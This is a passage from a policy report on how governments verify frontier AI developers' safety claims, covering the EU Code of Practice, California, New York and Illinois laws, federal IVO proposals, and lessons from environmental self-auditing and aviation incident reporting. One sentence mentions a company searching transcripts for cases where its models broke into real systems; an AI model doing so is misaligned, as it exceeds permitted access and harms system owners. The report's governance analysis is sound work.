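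The Commission will usually rely on what companies send it. Companies can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, which is voluntary. Signatories commit to having qualified, independent evaluators test models with serious risks, alongside their own staff. They can skip the independent evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator after a proper search, such as a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If they cannot find an evaluator, they have to allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk.

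Companies may need the second exception quite often, because there are few skilled evaluators. The Code probably needs this exception too, since under a strict rule a shortage of evaluators could block every release. But the exception also lets a company benefit from the shortage it might otherwise help to fix.

After release, signatories are supposed to give enough outside evaluators free access to the model, including its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories send their full reports to the Commission's AI Office and publish at most a summary.

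### "Trust but verify" in California

California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits, and commissioned a group of experts to advise on an alternative. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach. The legislature based SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, partly on that advice, and the governor signed it in September 2025.

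SB 53's main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, they must also report how they assessed catastrophic risks and how much outsiders were involved. According to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025), the law also protects whistleblowers, gives companies and the public a way to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties.

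*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, gives the fullest account of the reasoning behind SB 53. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench bad rules if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to get around this dilemma by producing evidence. Because companies know most about the technology, the law relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies are then supposed to verify the companies' claims.

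The law relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they report. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030. The California Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee reported that legislators dropped this requirement to meet opponents' concerns, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that without outside verification, the state may enforce the law only against fairly egregious violations. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, pointed out that the expert report behind the law had called transparency alone "insufficient".

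Anthropic's missing bioweapon filters show the difficulty. The company's public documents would have given the attorney general no reason to suspect the gap. The state could have learned of it only from an employee or from the company, which eventually disclosed it. Whistleblower protection helps only if someone inside has noticed the problem, and nobody at Anthropic had.

Singer and colleagues want California to go further than SB 53 by strengthening its evaluation ecosystem and making sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They are well placed to know what the law needs, but after finishing the work, some of them moved to organisations with a stake in the law. One writer joined Anthropic, another joined the state office that receives the incident reports, and an adviser to the project joined OpenAI.

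New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Like California's law, it leaves the assessment to the developer. Laws of this kind now commonly require published safety frameworks, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds the same requirement in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. CSIS sees a consensus emerging even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

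### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The act shares much of its text with the two earlier laws, but it is the only one that requires an outside audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them demonstrate that their processes work. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes the act as part of an emerging patchwork of state laws that developers will have to follow.

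The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each large frontier developer to hire an auditor every year from January 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier safety. It may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read these materials on the developer's premises and can forbid copies or notes.

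The auditor then writes a report that assesses the company's internal controls in detail and states whether the company has "substantially complied" with its duties. The report lists any material deviations and suggested improvements. It also names the people who did the audit and states their methods and conflicts of interest, which are among the details that evaluation reports have most often left out.

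The standard the auditor applies comes largely from the developer. The act requires a developer to write a framework on ten subjects and follow it, but for most of those subjects the developer only has to describe its approach. If a developer promises to reduce biological risk to "an acceptable level" and its executives decide that the level is acceptable, an auditor could confirm that they followed the procedure without assessing whether they were right. A developer can also change a promise it no longer wants to keep, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

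An audit of a company's promises can still be useful. It could catch a gap like Anthropic's if the company had promised to filter all its traffic. It is easier to enforce than a judgement about safety, because the company wrote the promises and can hardly claim they were unclear.

The state may have trouble using the audit's results. The auditor's report goes to the company, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted copy, and if they ask for access to the report, that access is redacted too. The company has to describe and justify its redactions and keep the full version. But the audit provisions give the state no right to demand that version, so the attorney general may have to decide whether to sue without seeing what the company removed. By contrast, METR was able to compare the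 public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report.

A company can face a penalty under the act for failing to have an audit, follow its own framework, publish a required document or report an incident, or for making a materially false statement that was not in good faith. A bad audit is not itself a violation. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can bring a case. A $3 million penalty is 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company the act covers, with revenue of $500 million, and 0.006% for a company with revenue of $50 billion. The EU's maximum for the $50 billion company would be 500 times as large.

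From January 2027, the act requires large developers to register with the state, so the state will know whose audits to expect. Developers must also pay the cost of administering the act, which should make enforcement less dependent on the state budget. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay until 2028 gives the field about a year and a half to build the expertise the audits will need.

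### Licensed verifiers in the federal proposals

Congress has not passed a comparable law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the director of CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, would have licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs). Large developers would have had to hire an IVO to audit them twice a year. The IVO would have reported to the director and could have referred violations to federal or state attorneys general.

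Besides checking compliance, IVOs would have judged whether a company's framework and safeguards were adequate, which Illinois's auditors do not have to do. But the government could not have blocked a release based on an audit. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, stressed that the draft relied on private audits after training and gave no agency a veto. The draft would have provided CAISI with $100 million a year.

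In exchange, the draft would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years, probably including those of California, New York and Illinois. The audit requirement would also have expired after three years. The House Democratic Commission on AI publicly opposed the draft within hours.

On 23 July the same group of legislators introduced a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The House sent it to two committees that day, according to LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would put a new under secretary for AI security at the Commerce Department in charge of licensing, instead of CAISI's director, and would divide developers into tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

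| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | A yearly audit of whether the company follows its framework |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same audit, plus a licensed IVO that reports at least every six months |

A company falls into a tier only if it meets both of that tier's conditions. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on AI but earned almost nothing, perhaps because it kept its best models for its own use, would need neither an audit nor an IVO. This is a serious gap in a bill that otherwise covers models companies use only internally.

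The IVO would judge whether the company had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as a comparison:

acceptable if anticipated benefits > probability of catastrophe × size of catastrophe

Suppose a law allows a model only if its benefits exceed its expected harm. A model that would bring $200 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion passes, because its expected harm is $100 billion. At 3% the expected harm is $300 billion, and the model fails. This rule addresses the question that matters, but nobody can estimate such a probability well enough to tell 1% from 3%. It would also accept a large risk to everyone if the benefits were large enough, whoever received them.

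The bill has stronger rules on who sees the result. The IVO sends each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company cannot edit it before the government sees it. The report must describe any limits on what the IVO could examine. The public gets a redacted copy, but the under secretary and the attorney general can get the full report. If an official thinks a redaction is too broad, the under secretary must review it within 30 days.

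Developers would still choose and pay their IVO, as Gujarat's plants did with their auditors. To discourage leniency, the government would have to withdraw an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless it had pointed out the problem and the developer had ignored it. A lenient IVO would therefore risk its whole business to keep one client. Injured people could rarely sue an IVO, however, because the bill gives licensed IVOs immunity except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury.

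The value of a licence would also depend on the expertise of the office that grants it. The under secretary would have to find every element of an applicant's testing plan adequate, which takes the kind of expertise that the federal centre has been losing. The system would start slowly. The government would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an IVO. If the bill had become law on 1 January 2027 and the government had met its deadline and issued a licence the same day, developers could have waited until mid-2028 to hire one.

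Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue for the bill in their *Fortune* article, *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, citing the summer's hacking incidents. The public learned of Anthropic's incidents only because the company chose to disclose them, and no independent institution would have found them otherwise. Freedman and Hadfield compare AI with aviation, where Boeing does not decide alone whether a plane is ready to fly.

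The comparison also supports a more cautious view, because an official approval can give false comfort if the regulator relies too heavily on others' checks. The US aviation regulator delegated much of the safety work on the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two of the planes crashed within five months. Freedman also runs Fathom, a non-profit that has promoted IVOs for years, so he has an interest in seeing them adopted. But his point about the incidents is still valid, and a verifier with access to Anthropic's test records would at least have had a chance of finding them first.

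### Certification that companies can decline

California has chosen to make independent verification available without requiring it. In September 2026 the governor signed SB 813, which sets up a voluntary framework for IVOs under the state's Government Operations Agency, and AB 1405, which creates a public registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity.

The first version of SB 813, which Fathom supported, was meant to give companies some protection from lawsuits if they met a heightened standard of care, for instance on children's safety, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight*. The law as signed seems to offer companies less. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* lists establishing IVOs, setting requirements for their expertise and independence, convening working groups on standards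 and identifying good methods of evaluation. It does not mention legal protection for companies that take part.

Customers and insurers can infer something about a company from its lack of a voluntary certificate, but only if most careful companies apply for one. Suppose six of ten developers are careful and four are careless, and the careless ones never apply. If five of the careful ones have certificates, an uncertified company has a 4 in 5 chance of being careless. If only one has a certificate, the chance is 4 in 9, or 44%, only slightly above the 40% of all developers who are careless. Without legal protection or pressure from customers, most careful companies seem unlikely to apply.

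Mandatory audits cover careless companies as well as careful ones, but a company that never wanted an audit has a strong incentive to look for an undemanding auditor and do only enough to pass. A voluntary scheme can set a higher standard, because companies that find it too demanding can stay out. According to the Assembly committee, one version of SB 813 would have included both minimum standards for compliance with California law and advanced standards for systems that substantially exceeded the law's requirements.

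The two approaches can also follow one another. Bogen told CIO Dive that California's laws are a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits". AB 1405 seems designed for such a system. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, auditors' duties in the bill's 2025 version, which legislators later amended, applied to any audit that state law requires. California has no such requirement for frontier models, but if it passes one, the registry will already exist. OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement for independent technical assessments, but called the California laws a step in the right direction.

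California IVOs may not be available to hire for some time. SB 813 takes effect in January 2027, but according to CalMatters, a June version of the bill gave the state agency until January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating IVOs. Virginia's law only requires officials to study whether a system of IVOs would be feasible.

### Arrangements with no legal force

Much government work on AI assessment is advisory. The best-known US example is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Any organisation can use the framework, usually to assess itself. NIST does not see the results or penalise organisations that ignore the framework.

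Advice like this can gain some legal force indirectly. Illinois will require developers to describe how they incorporate national standards into their safety frameworks, and to follow what they write. If a company says in its framework that it tests models as NIST recommends, the attorney general can enforce that commitment.

The UK AI Security Institute has more expertise than most regulators, but it has no statutory power to make a company hand over a model or to impose fines. It tests models by agreement. Companies are probably more willing to show it early models because they have less to fear from an adviser than from an enforcer, but those with the most to hide can decline.

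US federal policy is similar for now. In spring 2026 the White House asked Congress not to create any new body to regulate AI. By June the president had signed an executive order setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call. Breaking the pledge that AI developers made in the White House accord later that year carries no fine of its own, but a company that falsely told customers it had kept the pledge might violate consumer protection law.

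The EU's Code of Practice and the White House accord are both voluntary. A company that refuses to sign the Code still has to comply with the AI Act, while a company that leaves the accord has no federal duty to have its models assessed.

### How New York City's audit law failed

New York City has the longest experience with mandatory AI audits. Its Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023. A first violation carries a fine of up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, and each day an employer uses a tool without an audit counts as a separate violation.

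A few months later, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for these documents from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. Their paper, *Null Compliance* (2024), reports that only 18 employers (4.6%) had posted an audit and 13 (3.3%) had posted a notice to applicants.

The study could not show how many of the others were breaking the law. An employer needs an audit only if its tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and the city interpreted this narrowly, exempting a tool if a manager gives other factors as much weight. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, and they do not have to disclose what they decided. If an employer has no audit on its website, outsiders cannot tell whether it is violating the law or has concluded that the law does not apply, a situation Wright and colleagues called "null compliance".

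The department could have asked employers, but it mostly waited for complaints, and it received only two. Applicants rarely know that software has rejected them, let alone whether anyone has audited it. Those who tried to complain might not have got through. When the New York State Comptroller's auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75% did not reach the right department.

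The Comptroller's audit, published in December 2025, also tested the department's own checks. The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, but when the auditors reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential cases. The evidence was largely on the companies' public websites, so the department lacked the skill or the effort to interpret it.

The law would have had a limited effect even with good enforcement. It sets no minimum for the impact ratio, so an employer whose tool selects women half as often as men complies by publishing that figure. An applicant could use the figure in a discrimination claim under other laws, which gives employers another reason to decide that their tools are exempt.

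Illinois has avoided some of these mistakes. Its law applies to developers above a fixed level of computing power and revenue, so a company cannot escape by claiming that a person makes the final decision. Only a few companies are covered, and they have to register and submit their audits, so the state will notice a missing audit without waiting for a complaint. But Illinois, like the city, requires an audit without setting a result that the audit must reach. Its attorney general will also need staff who can find the faults in a frontier safety report, which is harder than checking a website for a missing page.

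## How the threat of penalties changes what companies test and disclose

A penalty for breaking a safety rule gives a company a reason to follow the rule, but it can also discourage the company from checking whether it does. When a company looks for flaws in an AI system, it creates test results, messages and reports that a regulator or a court may later obtain. CDT (2025) counts these records among the benefits of self-assessment, because outsiders can use them for oversight. But the company's lawyers may see the same records as a liability and advise against testing. If the company follows that advice, enforcement has reduced the information it has for managing its risks.

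### When it pays not to look

In an invented example, a test costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of finding a flaw. Fixing the flaw would cost the company $3 million, and leaving it unfixed would cost $10 million.

value of testing = 0.2 × (10 − 3 − expected penalty for what the test reveals) − 1

| Rule | Calculation | Advantage of testing over not testing |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.2 × 7 − 1 | 0.4 |
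| Discovery adds an expected penalty of 4 | 0.2 × 3 − 1 | −0.4 |
| The authority waives penalties for flaws found and fixed | 0.2 × 7 − 1 | 0.4 |
| Discovery adds 4, but not testing carries an expected penalty of 0.5 | −0.4 + 0.5 | 0.1 |

With a penalty of 4 for what it discovers, the company is better off skipping the test. The authority can change this by waiving the penalty, or by making the expected penalty for not testing higher than 0.4. For the second approach, the authority needs a good chance of catching companies that don't test. If the maximum fine were $1 million, as it is for each violation of California's SB 53, that chance would have to be above 40%.

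A record of testing can also help a company. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* notes that companies facing lawsuits can benefit from more information about which processes are defensible. But a record of careful testing helps most when the tests find little. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems. A company that expected a fine for each new case would have had a reason to stop after the first 141,000 transcripts.

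### Charging more for ignorance

Environmental regulators faced this problem decades ago. The Coors Brewing Company reviewed its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and found that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. Colorado then sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never have known about if Coors had not disclosed them. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) uses the case to introduce a model of how fines affect a company that has to investigate before it can fix problems.

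In the model, the authority first sets the fine so that a company that has investigated expects to pay an amount equal to the harm it causes. Such a company fixes every problem that would cost less to fix than the harm it would cause. But investigating leaves evidence that makes the company easier to catch. A company that hasn't investigated therefore expects to pay less than the harm it causes, and gains too little from finding out whether it has a problem. A company that investigates may also find problems that are too expensive to fix, and it is then fined for them more often than if it hadn't investigated. Both effects lead companies to investigate less than they should.

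Pfaff and Sanchirico's solution is to fine companies more if they did not investigate, so that the expected fine equals the harm either way. The authority usually can't observe how hard a company looked, but it can use other signs. For example, it can consider how it caught the company. Suppose a violation does 3 million of harm. The authority catches 30% of companies that investigated and 15% of those that did not. It finds a revealing internal document in 70% of the cases it catches in the first group and 20% in the second. It then charges 4 million if it found such a document and 24 million if it did not:

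expected fine after investigating = 0.21 × 4 + 0.09 × 24 = 3 million

expected fine without investigating = 0.03 × 4 + 0.12 × 24 = 3 million

These probabilities come from the paper. It gives the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but the arithmetic works only if the fine is one and one-third times the harm, which is the figure used here.

This scheme would be hard to defend in public. A memo showing that managers knew about a danger and ignored it would reduce the company's fine, whereas in criminal law knowledge usually makes an offence worse. The paper also makes a proposal that is easier to accept: the authority would add an extra fine only for problems that the company would have fixed if it had looked. Anthropic's missing bioweapon filters fit this description, since the company fixed the gap once it knew. A company would pay extra for not having found such a gap, but not for a flaw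 that nobody yet knows how to repair. The authority would need a reasonable idea of what each repair costs.

### What polluters chose to confess

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took a different approach in its 1995 Audit Policy, which rewards companies for disclosing violations. One part of a fine recovers what the company gained by breaking the rule, and the other reflects the gravity of the offence. If the company found the violation through systematic auditing, reported it promptly and fixed it, the agency waives the gravity part but still recovers the gain.

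By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and the EPA presented this as a success. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) examined what the companies had disclosed by comparing 137 cases under the policy, covering about 3,400 violations, with cases from the EPA's ordinary enforcement between 1994 and 1999.

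| | Disclosed under the policy | Found by ordinary enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Failures to report or keep records | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Other violations, including emissions | 8.5% | 83.0% |
| Average fine per violation, before any reduction under the policy | $5,674 | $17,800 (administrative cases only) |

In one case, the telephone company GTE reported that it had failed to notify authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest that companies may have used minor confessions like this as a "red herring" to distract the regulator from worse violations, but they had no data that could confirm it.

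The way the EPA reduces fines offers a less sinister explanation. A company that cares only about the expected cost should disclose a violation if:

chance of being caught > 1 − share of the fine that the authority waives

The EPA waived about 98% of GTE's fine, so disclosure was worthwhile if GTE thought it had more than about a 2% chance of being caught. But a company that discloses must still pay back what it saved by not installing pollution controls. If those savings make up half the fine, disclosure is worthwhile only if the company thinks it has more than a 50% chance of being caught. A similar waiver for AI companies would probably lead many to disclose missing forms, but few to disclose that they had gained months on a competitor by releasing a model without proper tests.

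The disclosures may understate what the policy achieved, because they leave out any violations that companies found and fixed without telling the EPA. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also moved enforcement resources away from these companies, which the improvement seemed to justify. However, a working-paper version found strong evidence of these effects only at facilities with clean past records, so regulators have little reason to inspect a company with a bad record any less because it disclosed a violation.

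Enforcement also appears to be what makes companies disclose violations. In *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*, Toffel and Short (2007) report from a review of earlier research that facilities were more likely to disclose their own violations after a recent inspection or prosecution, or when a regulator had singled them out for closer scrutiny. A waiver gives a company little reason to disclose if it doesn't expect to be caught. New York City received two complaints under its hiring-tool law, so employers there would have had almost no reason to report themselves.

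### Protecting documents and forgiving violations

Many US states went further than the EPA. Some created an audit privilege, which keeps a company's environmental audit out of evidence in legal proceedings, although a regulator can still penalise a violation it proves with other evidence. Others offered complete immunity from penalties for violations that companies report themselves.

Guerrero and Innes (2008), in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, used differences between states to estimate how privilege and immunity affect pollution. They tracked toxic emissions from 93 industries across the 50 states from 1989 to 2003, and controlled for national trends and for lasting differences between industries in different states. In their simpler model, privilege reduced emissions by about 16% of the average, while complete immunity raised them by about 12%. When the model also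 accounted for the previous year's emissions, the reduction was about 8% and the increase about 4.5%. The published version, *Self-Policing Statutes* (Guerrero and Innes, 2013), found effects in the same directions.

All but two of the 22 states with immunity laws also had privilege laws. If the two effects add up, as the models assume, a state with both would have cut its emissions by only about 4%, and immunity would have cancelled most of the benefit of privilege. The exact percentages are uncertain because the study did not measure how many audits companies carried out and states did not adopt their laws at random. The difference between the two protections still makes sense.

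The earlier example shows why immunity can backfire. Suppose the company could also spend 1.8 million on more careful design that would prevent the flaw.

| What the company does | Expected cost if discovery adds a penalty of 4 | Expected cost if the authority waives the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Designs carefully and does not test | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Tests and fixes what it finds | 1 + 0.2 × 7 = 2.4 | 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.6 |
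| Neither | 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 | 2.0 |

The waiver makes testing cheaper than careful design, so the company stops preventing the flaw and relies on finding it. This does little harm if the test is reliable and the company fixes the flaw before anyone gets hurt. Relying on tests would be worse than prevention for a dangerous ability that tests often miss. Privilege weakens the incentive to prevent flaws less than the waiver does, because a company remains liable for violations that others discover.

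### Confidential reports in aviation

Airlines and their regulators want to hear about near misses because the crew survives and can explain what went wrong. But a pilot who reports one often has to admit a mistake. In May 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited such reports and promised not to use them against the people who sent them. Pilots and others in aviation distrusted the promise because the FAA could also punish them. According to Reynard's *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, the FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power to enforce aviation rules, to take over collecting the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976.

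A report passes through several steps:

1. A lawyer reads it and forwards any report of a crime to the Justice Department and any report of an accident to the accident investigators.
2. An expert in the relevant kind of flying or air traffic control studies the rest, and may phone the reporter for more detail.
3. Staff remove the names of people and companies and return the identifying strip to the reporter, who can use it to prove that they filed on time.
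4. NASA sends out warnings about urgent hazards and makes the anonymous reports available for research.

Reynard distinguishes two protections for reporters. Use immunity means the FAA may not use the report as evidence. Transactional immunity means the reporter escapes punishment for the incident itself, even if the FAA proves the violation from other evidence. Reynard thought a reporting system could work without transactional immunity but not without use immunity. The FAA narrowed transactional immunity in 1979, and the system survived. In its first 19 years it received over 297,000 reports, and people admitted to human error in more than 70% of them. It now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, according to NASA's *CALLBACK*.

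Companies and individuals may report less when confidentiality fails. In 1997, a freedom-of-information law required Denmark's aviation authority to release the contents of incident reports. Accident investigators stopped giving the authority extra information, and by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, as the authority's quality director told a conference (Christensen, 2007, *Learning from Incidents*). Elsewhere, reporting fell dramatically or stopped when courts threatened to expose the people who contributed to a confidential system (Dekker and Laursen, 2007, *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting*).

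In 2001, the Danish parliament required people in aviation to report incidents, barred the authority from disclosing the reports, and banned prosecuting anyone on the basis of a report they filed. Over the next two years, reports of flight incidents rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). Since all three changes came at once, the increase cannot show which of them mattered most. Some of the increase may also have been a recovery from an earlier drop. If flight reports had also halved from their 1996 level by 1998 and stayed there, a 75% increase would have brought them back to only about 88% of that level.

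The reports did help the authority discover that aircraft were entering runways without permission, mainly on leisure flights at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. The authority ran a safety campaign, and reported cases in private aviation fell from 52 in 2003 to 9 in 2006.

Accidents need a different arrangement because the public will not accept a crash without consequences. Reynard writes that fear of liability often keeps surviving crew members from admitting errors to investigators. International aviation rules therefore give accident investigators the sole task of preventing future accidents and leave blame to others. In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board looks for the cause of a crash but cannot fine the airline, and the law keeps its accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. The FAA and the courts can still gather their own evidence.

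AI has no such board. METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI agreed to it. OpenAI's staff had to consider that anything they told the investigators might later appear in a lawsuit.

### How disclosure can hide wrongdoing

The FAA also runs programmes in which airlines disclose their own violations directly to the agency. In 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had flown aircraft past the deadline for mandatory fuselage inspections, and it later put the number at 46. DOT OIG, the inspector general's office at the US Department of Transportation, found that after the disclosure several of these aircraft flew repeatedly into airports where they could have been inspected. When Southwest inspected its aircraft, it found that five had cracks that could have led the fuselage to break apart.

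Disclosing violations had become a substitute for fixing them. DOT OIG blamed an "overly collaborative relationship" in which the local FAA office repeatedly accepted disclosures of the same kind of violation. The problem recurred. A later FAA investigation found that the office had accepted ineligible Southwest events, including two accidents in 2019, into a voluntary disclosure programme. In a separate audit, DOT OIG told the FAA to retrain the office's inspectors in how to use the programme.

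The programmes have conditions that should prevent this.

| Condition | EPA Audit Policy | FAA waiver for people who report to NASA |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 21 days after discovering the violation | 10 days after the violation |
| Repair | Within 60 days, with steps to prevent a repeat | None stated |
| Repeat violations | No waiver if they form a pattern | No waiver if the FAA found a violation in the previous five years |
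| Excluded | Violations that caused or may cause serious harm | Accidents, crimes and deliberate violations |
| What remains | The company repays what it gained | The FAA can record a violation but imposes no fine or suspension |

Southwest's case shows that such conditions depend on the official who applies them. An inspector can be tempted to accept a disclosure because doing so avoids a dispute with the airline, and the public may never find out. An AI regulator would face the same temptation in its weekly dealings with a handful of large companies. It could reduce the temptation by having officials outside the company's supervisory team decide whether a disclosure qualifies, and by publishing how often each company receives a waiver.

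### Liability shields for AI companies

Current AI proposals mostly protect companies for passing an assessment, which has a different effect from protecting them for disclosing a flaw. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the shield from lawsuits in the first version of California's SB 813 and a milder one that Connecticut enacted in spring 2026. Connecticut's pilot lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five independent verification organisations, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it.

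Supporters see the shield as payment for extra care. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which backed the California bill, told Axios that it "creates a system of less risk than the industry standard". This could be true if the certificate demands a lot. But a shield also reduces what an undiscovered flaw costs the company. If it reduced that cost from 10 million to 6 million in the earlier example, the value of a test would be:

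0.2 × (6 − 3) − 1 = −0.4 million

So the shield could discourage the company from running any test that the certificate doesn't require. This is a serious drawback in a field where nobody yet knows all the tests a company should run. By contrast, a waiver for flaws that a company finds and fixes rewards it for looking further.

LawAI also objects that developers would typically choose and pay their certifiers. A lenient certificate would give a company a legal defence as well as good publicity. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Connecticut's approach is safer in this respect than a full shield, because an injured person can still argue that the certificate was undeserved.

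Some proposals protect the assessor instead. The House draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act included a liability shield for verification organisations, as Zweifel-Keegan noted, and the bill itself keeps one. Without protection, an assessor might hedge every finding or refuse the work. But the fear of being sued is also one of the few things that deter leniency. The auditor in the example about who pays had a 10% chance of losing 5 million if it hid a problem. If 3 million of that were damages, immunity would cut its expected loss from 0.5 million to 0.2 million.

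The environmental evidence suggests a narrower protection for AI companies. A law could keep an internal test report out of evidence if the company fixed the problem by a deadline, while leaving the company liable for any harm it caused. The authority could still use transcripts, logs and other records that the company keeps anyway. But people harmed by an AI system could lose their best evidence of what the company knew. No current proposal described here takes quite this form.

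### Legal protection for outside researchers

Outside researchers gain much less than a company does from finding a flaw. The company in the example saves 10 million, while a researcher might get a publication, so even a small risk of a lawsuit or a suspended account may be enough to stop the researcher's work.

In software security, companies offer safe harbours, which are promises not to pursue researchers who act in good faith, and the US Department of Justice has its own safeguards for these researchers. In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for similar protection for AI evaluation, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that at a workshop that October, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that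 existing protections cover security testing and that the law needs to explicitly cover tests for bias, toxicity and other harmful outputs.

Geiger added that real examples of research abandoned for legal reasons would help make the case, which suggests that the evidence was still thin. Such examples are hard to collect because researchers who drop a project rarely announce it.

A safe harbour could also protect an attacker who claims to be doing research. Software security deals with this partly through agreed rules on whom to tell about a flaw and when. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the workshop that AI had no such routine. If a flaw in one company's model affects every product built on it, a researcher may not know whom to warn. A safe harbour for AI would therefore work better with a common reporting channel, and could require researchers to use it before publishing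 anything dangerous.

### One body or two

A government can have one body both advise and penalise companies, or it can separate the two jobs. Combining them makes good use of scarce experts, and a body that sees many companies' problems in confidence will know better where to look for violations. But companies will tell the body less if it can fine them for what they say.

In aviation, the US solved this by moving the reports to NASA, while Denmark left them with the aviation authority and restricted what the authority could do with them. Both countries then received large numbers of reports, so a separate body is not essential if the law is clear enough. However, Denmark had to change its law, and the FAA's promise in 1975 was not enough even though nobody had yet shown that the FAA would break it. A memorandum of understanding between an AI company and a regulator would be closer to the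 FAA's promise than to Denmark's law.

Enforcement can also weaken when the same office receives a company's disclosures and decides what to do about them. The FAA office that supervised Southwest did both, and it became too friendly with the airline to act. A separate enforcement body would have had less of a working relationship to protect.

For AI, the UK AI Security Institute is the nearest equivalent to NASA, because it has technical skill and no power to fine. The US centre has been in a similar position as a voluntary testing service. The House draft would have given it a role in audits, which might have made companies more reluctant to show it early models. The FRONTIER Act would move that role to another office in the same department, which does little to protect confidentiality unless the law also limits what the offices may tell each other.

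The EU has mostly combined the jobs of collecting safety reports and enforcing the law. Companies that sign the Code of Practice send their full safety reports to the AI Office, which also helps enforce the AI Act. This makes sense for reports the law requires, since they exist partly to show whether a company complies. It works less well for near misses that companies don't have to report. For those, the EU could copy aviation and let companies report to a technical body that removes their names, forwards any case of actual harm to the Commission and warns other developers about the rest. Keeping companies anonymous would be harder than in aviation, because there are so few frontier developers that a detailed description could identify the company. Companies' protection would then have to come mainly from the legal limit on using the report.

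## What happens after an assessment finds a problem

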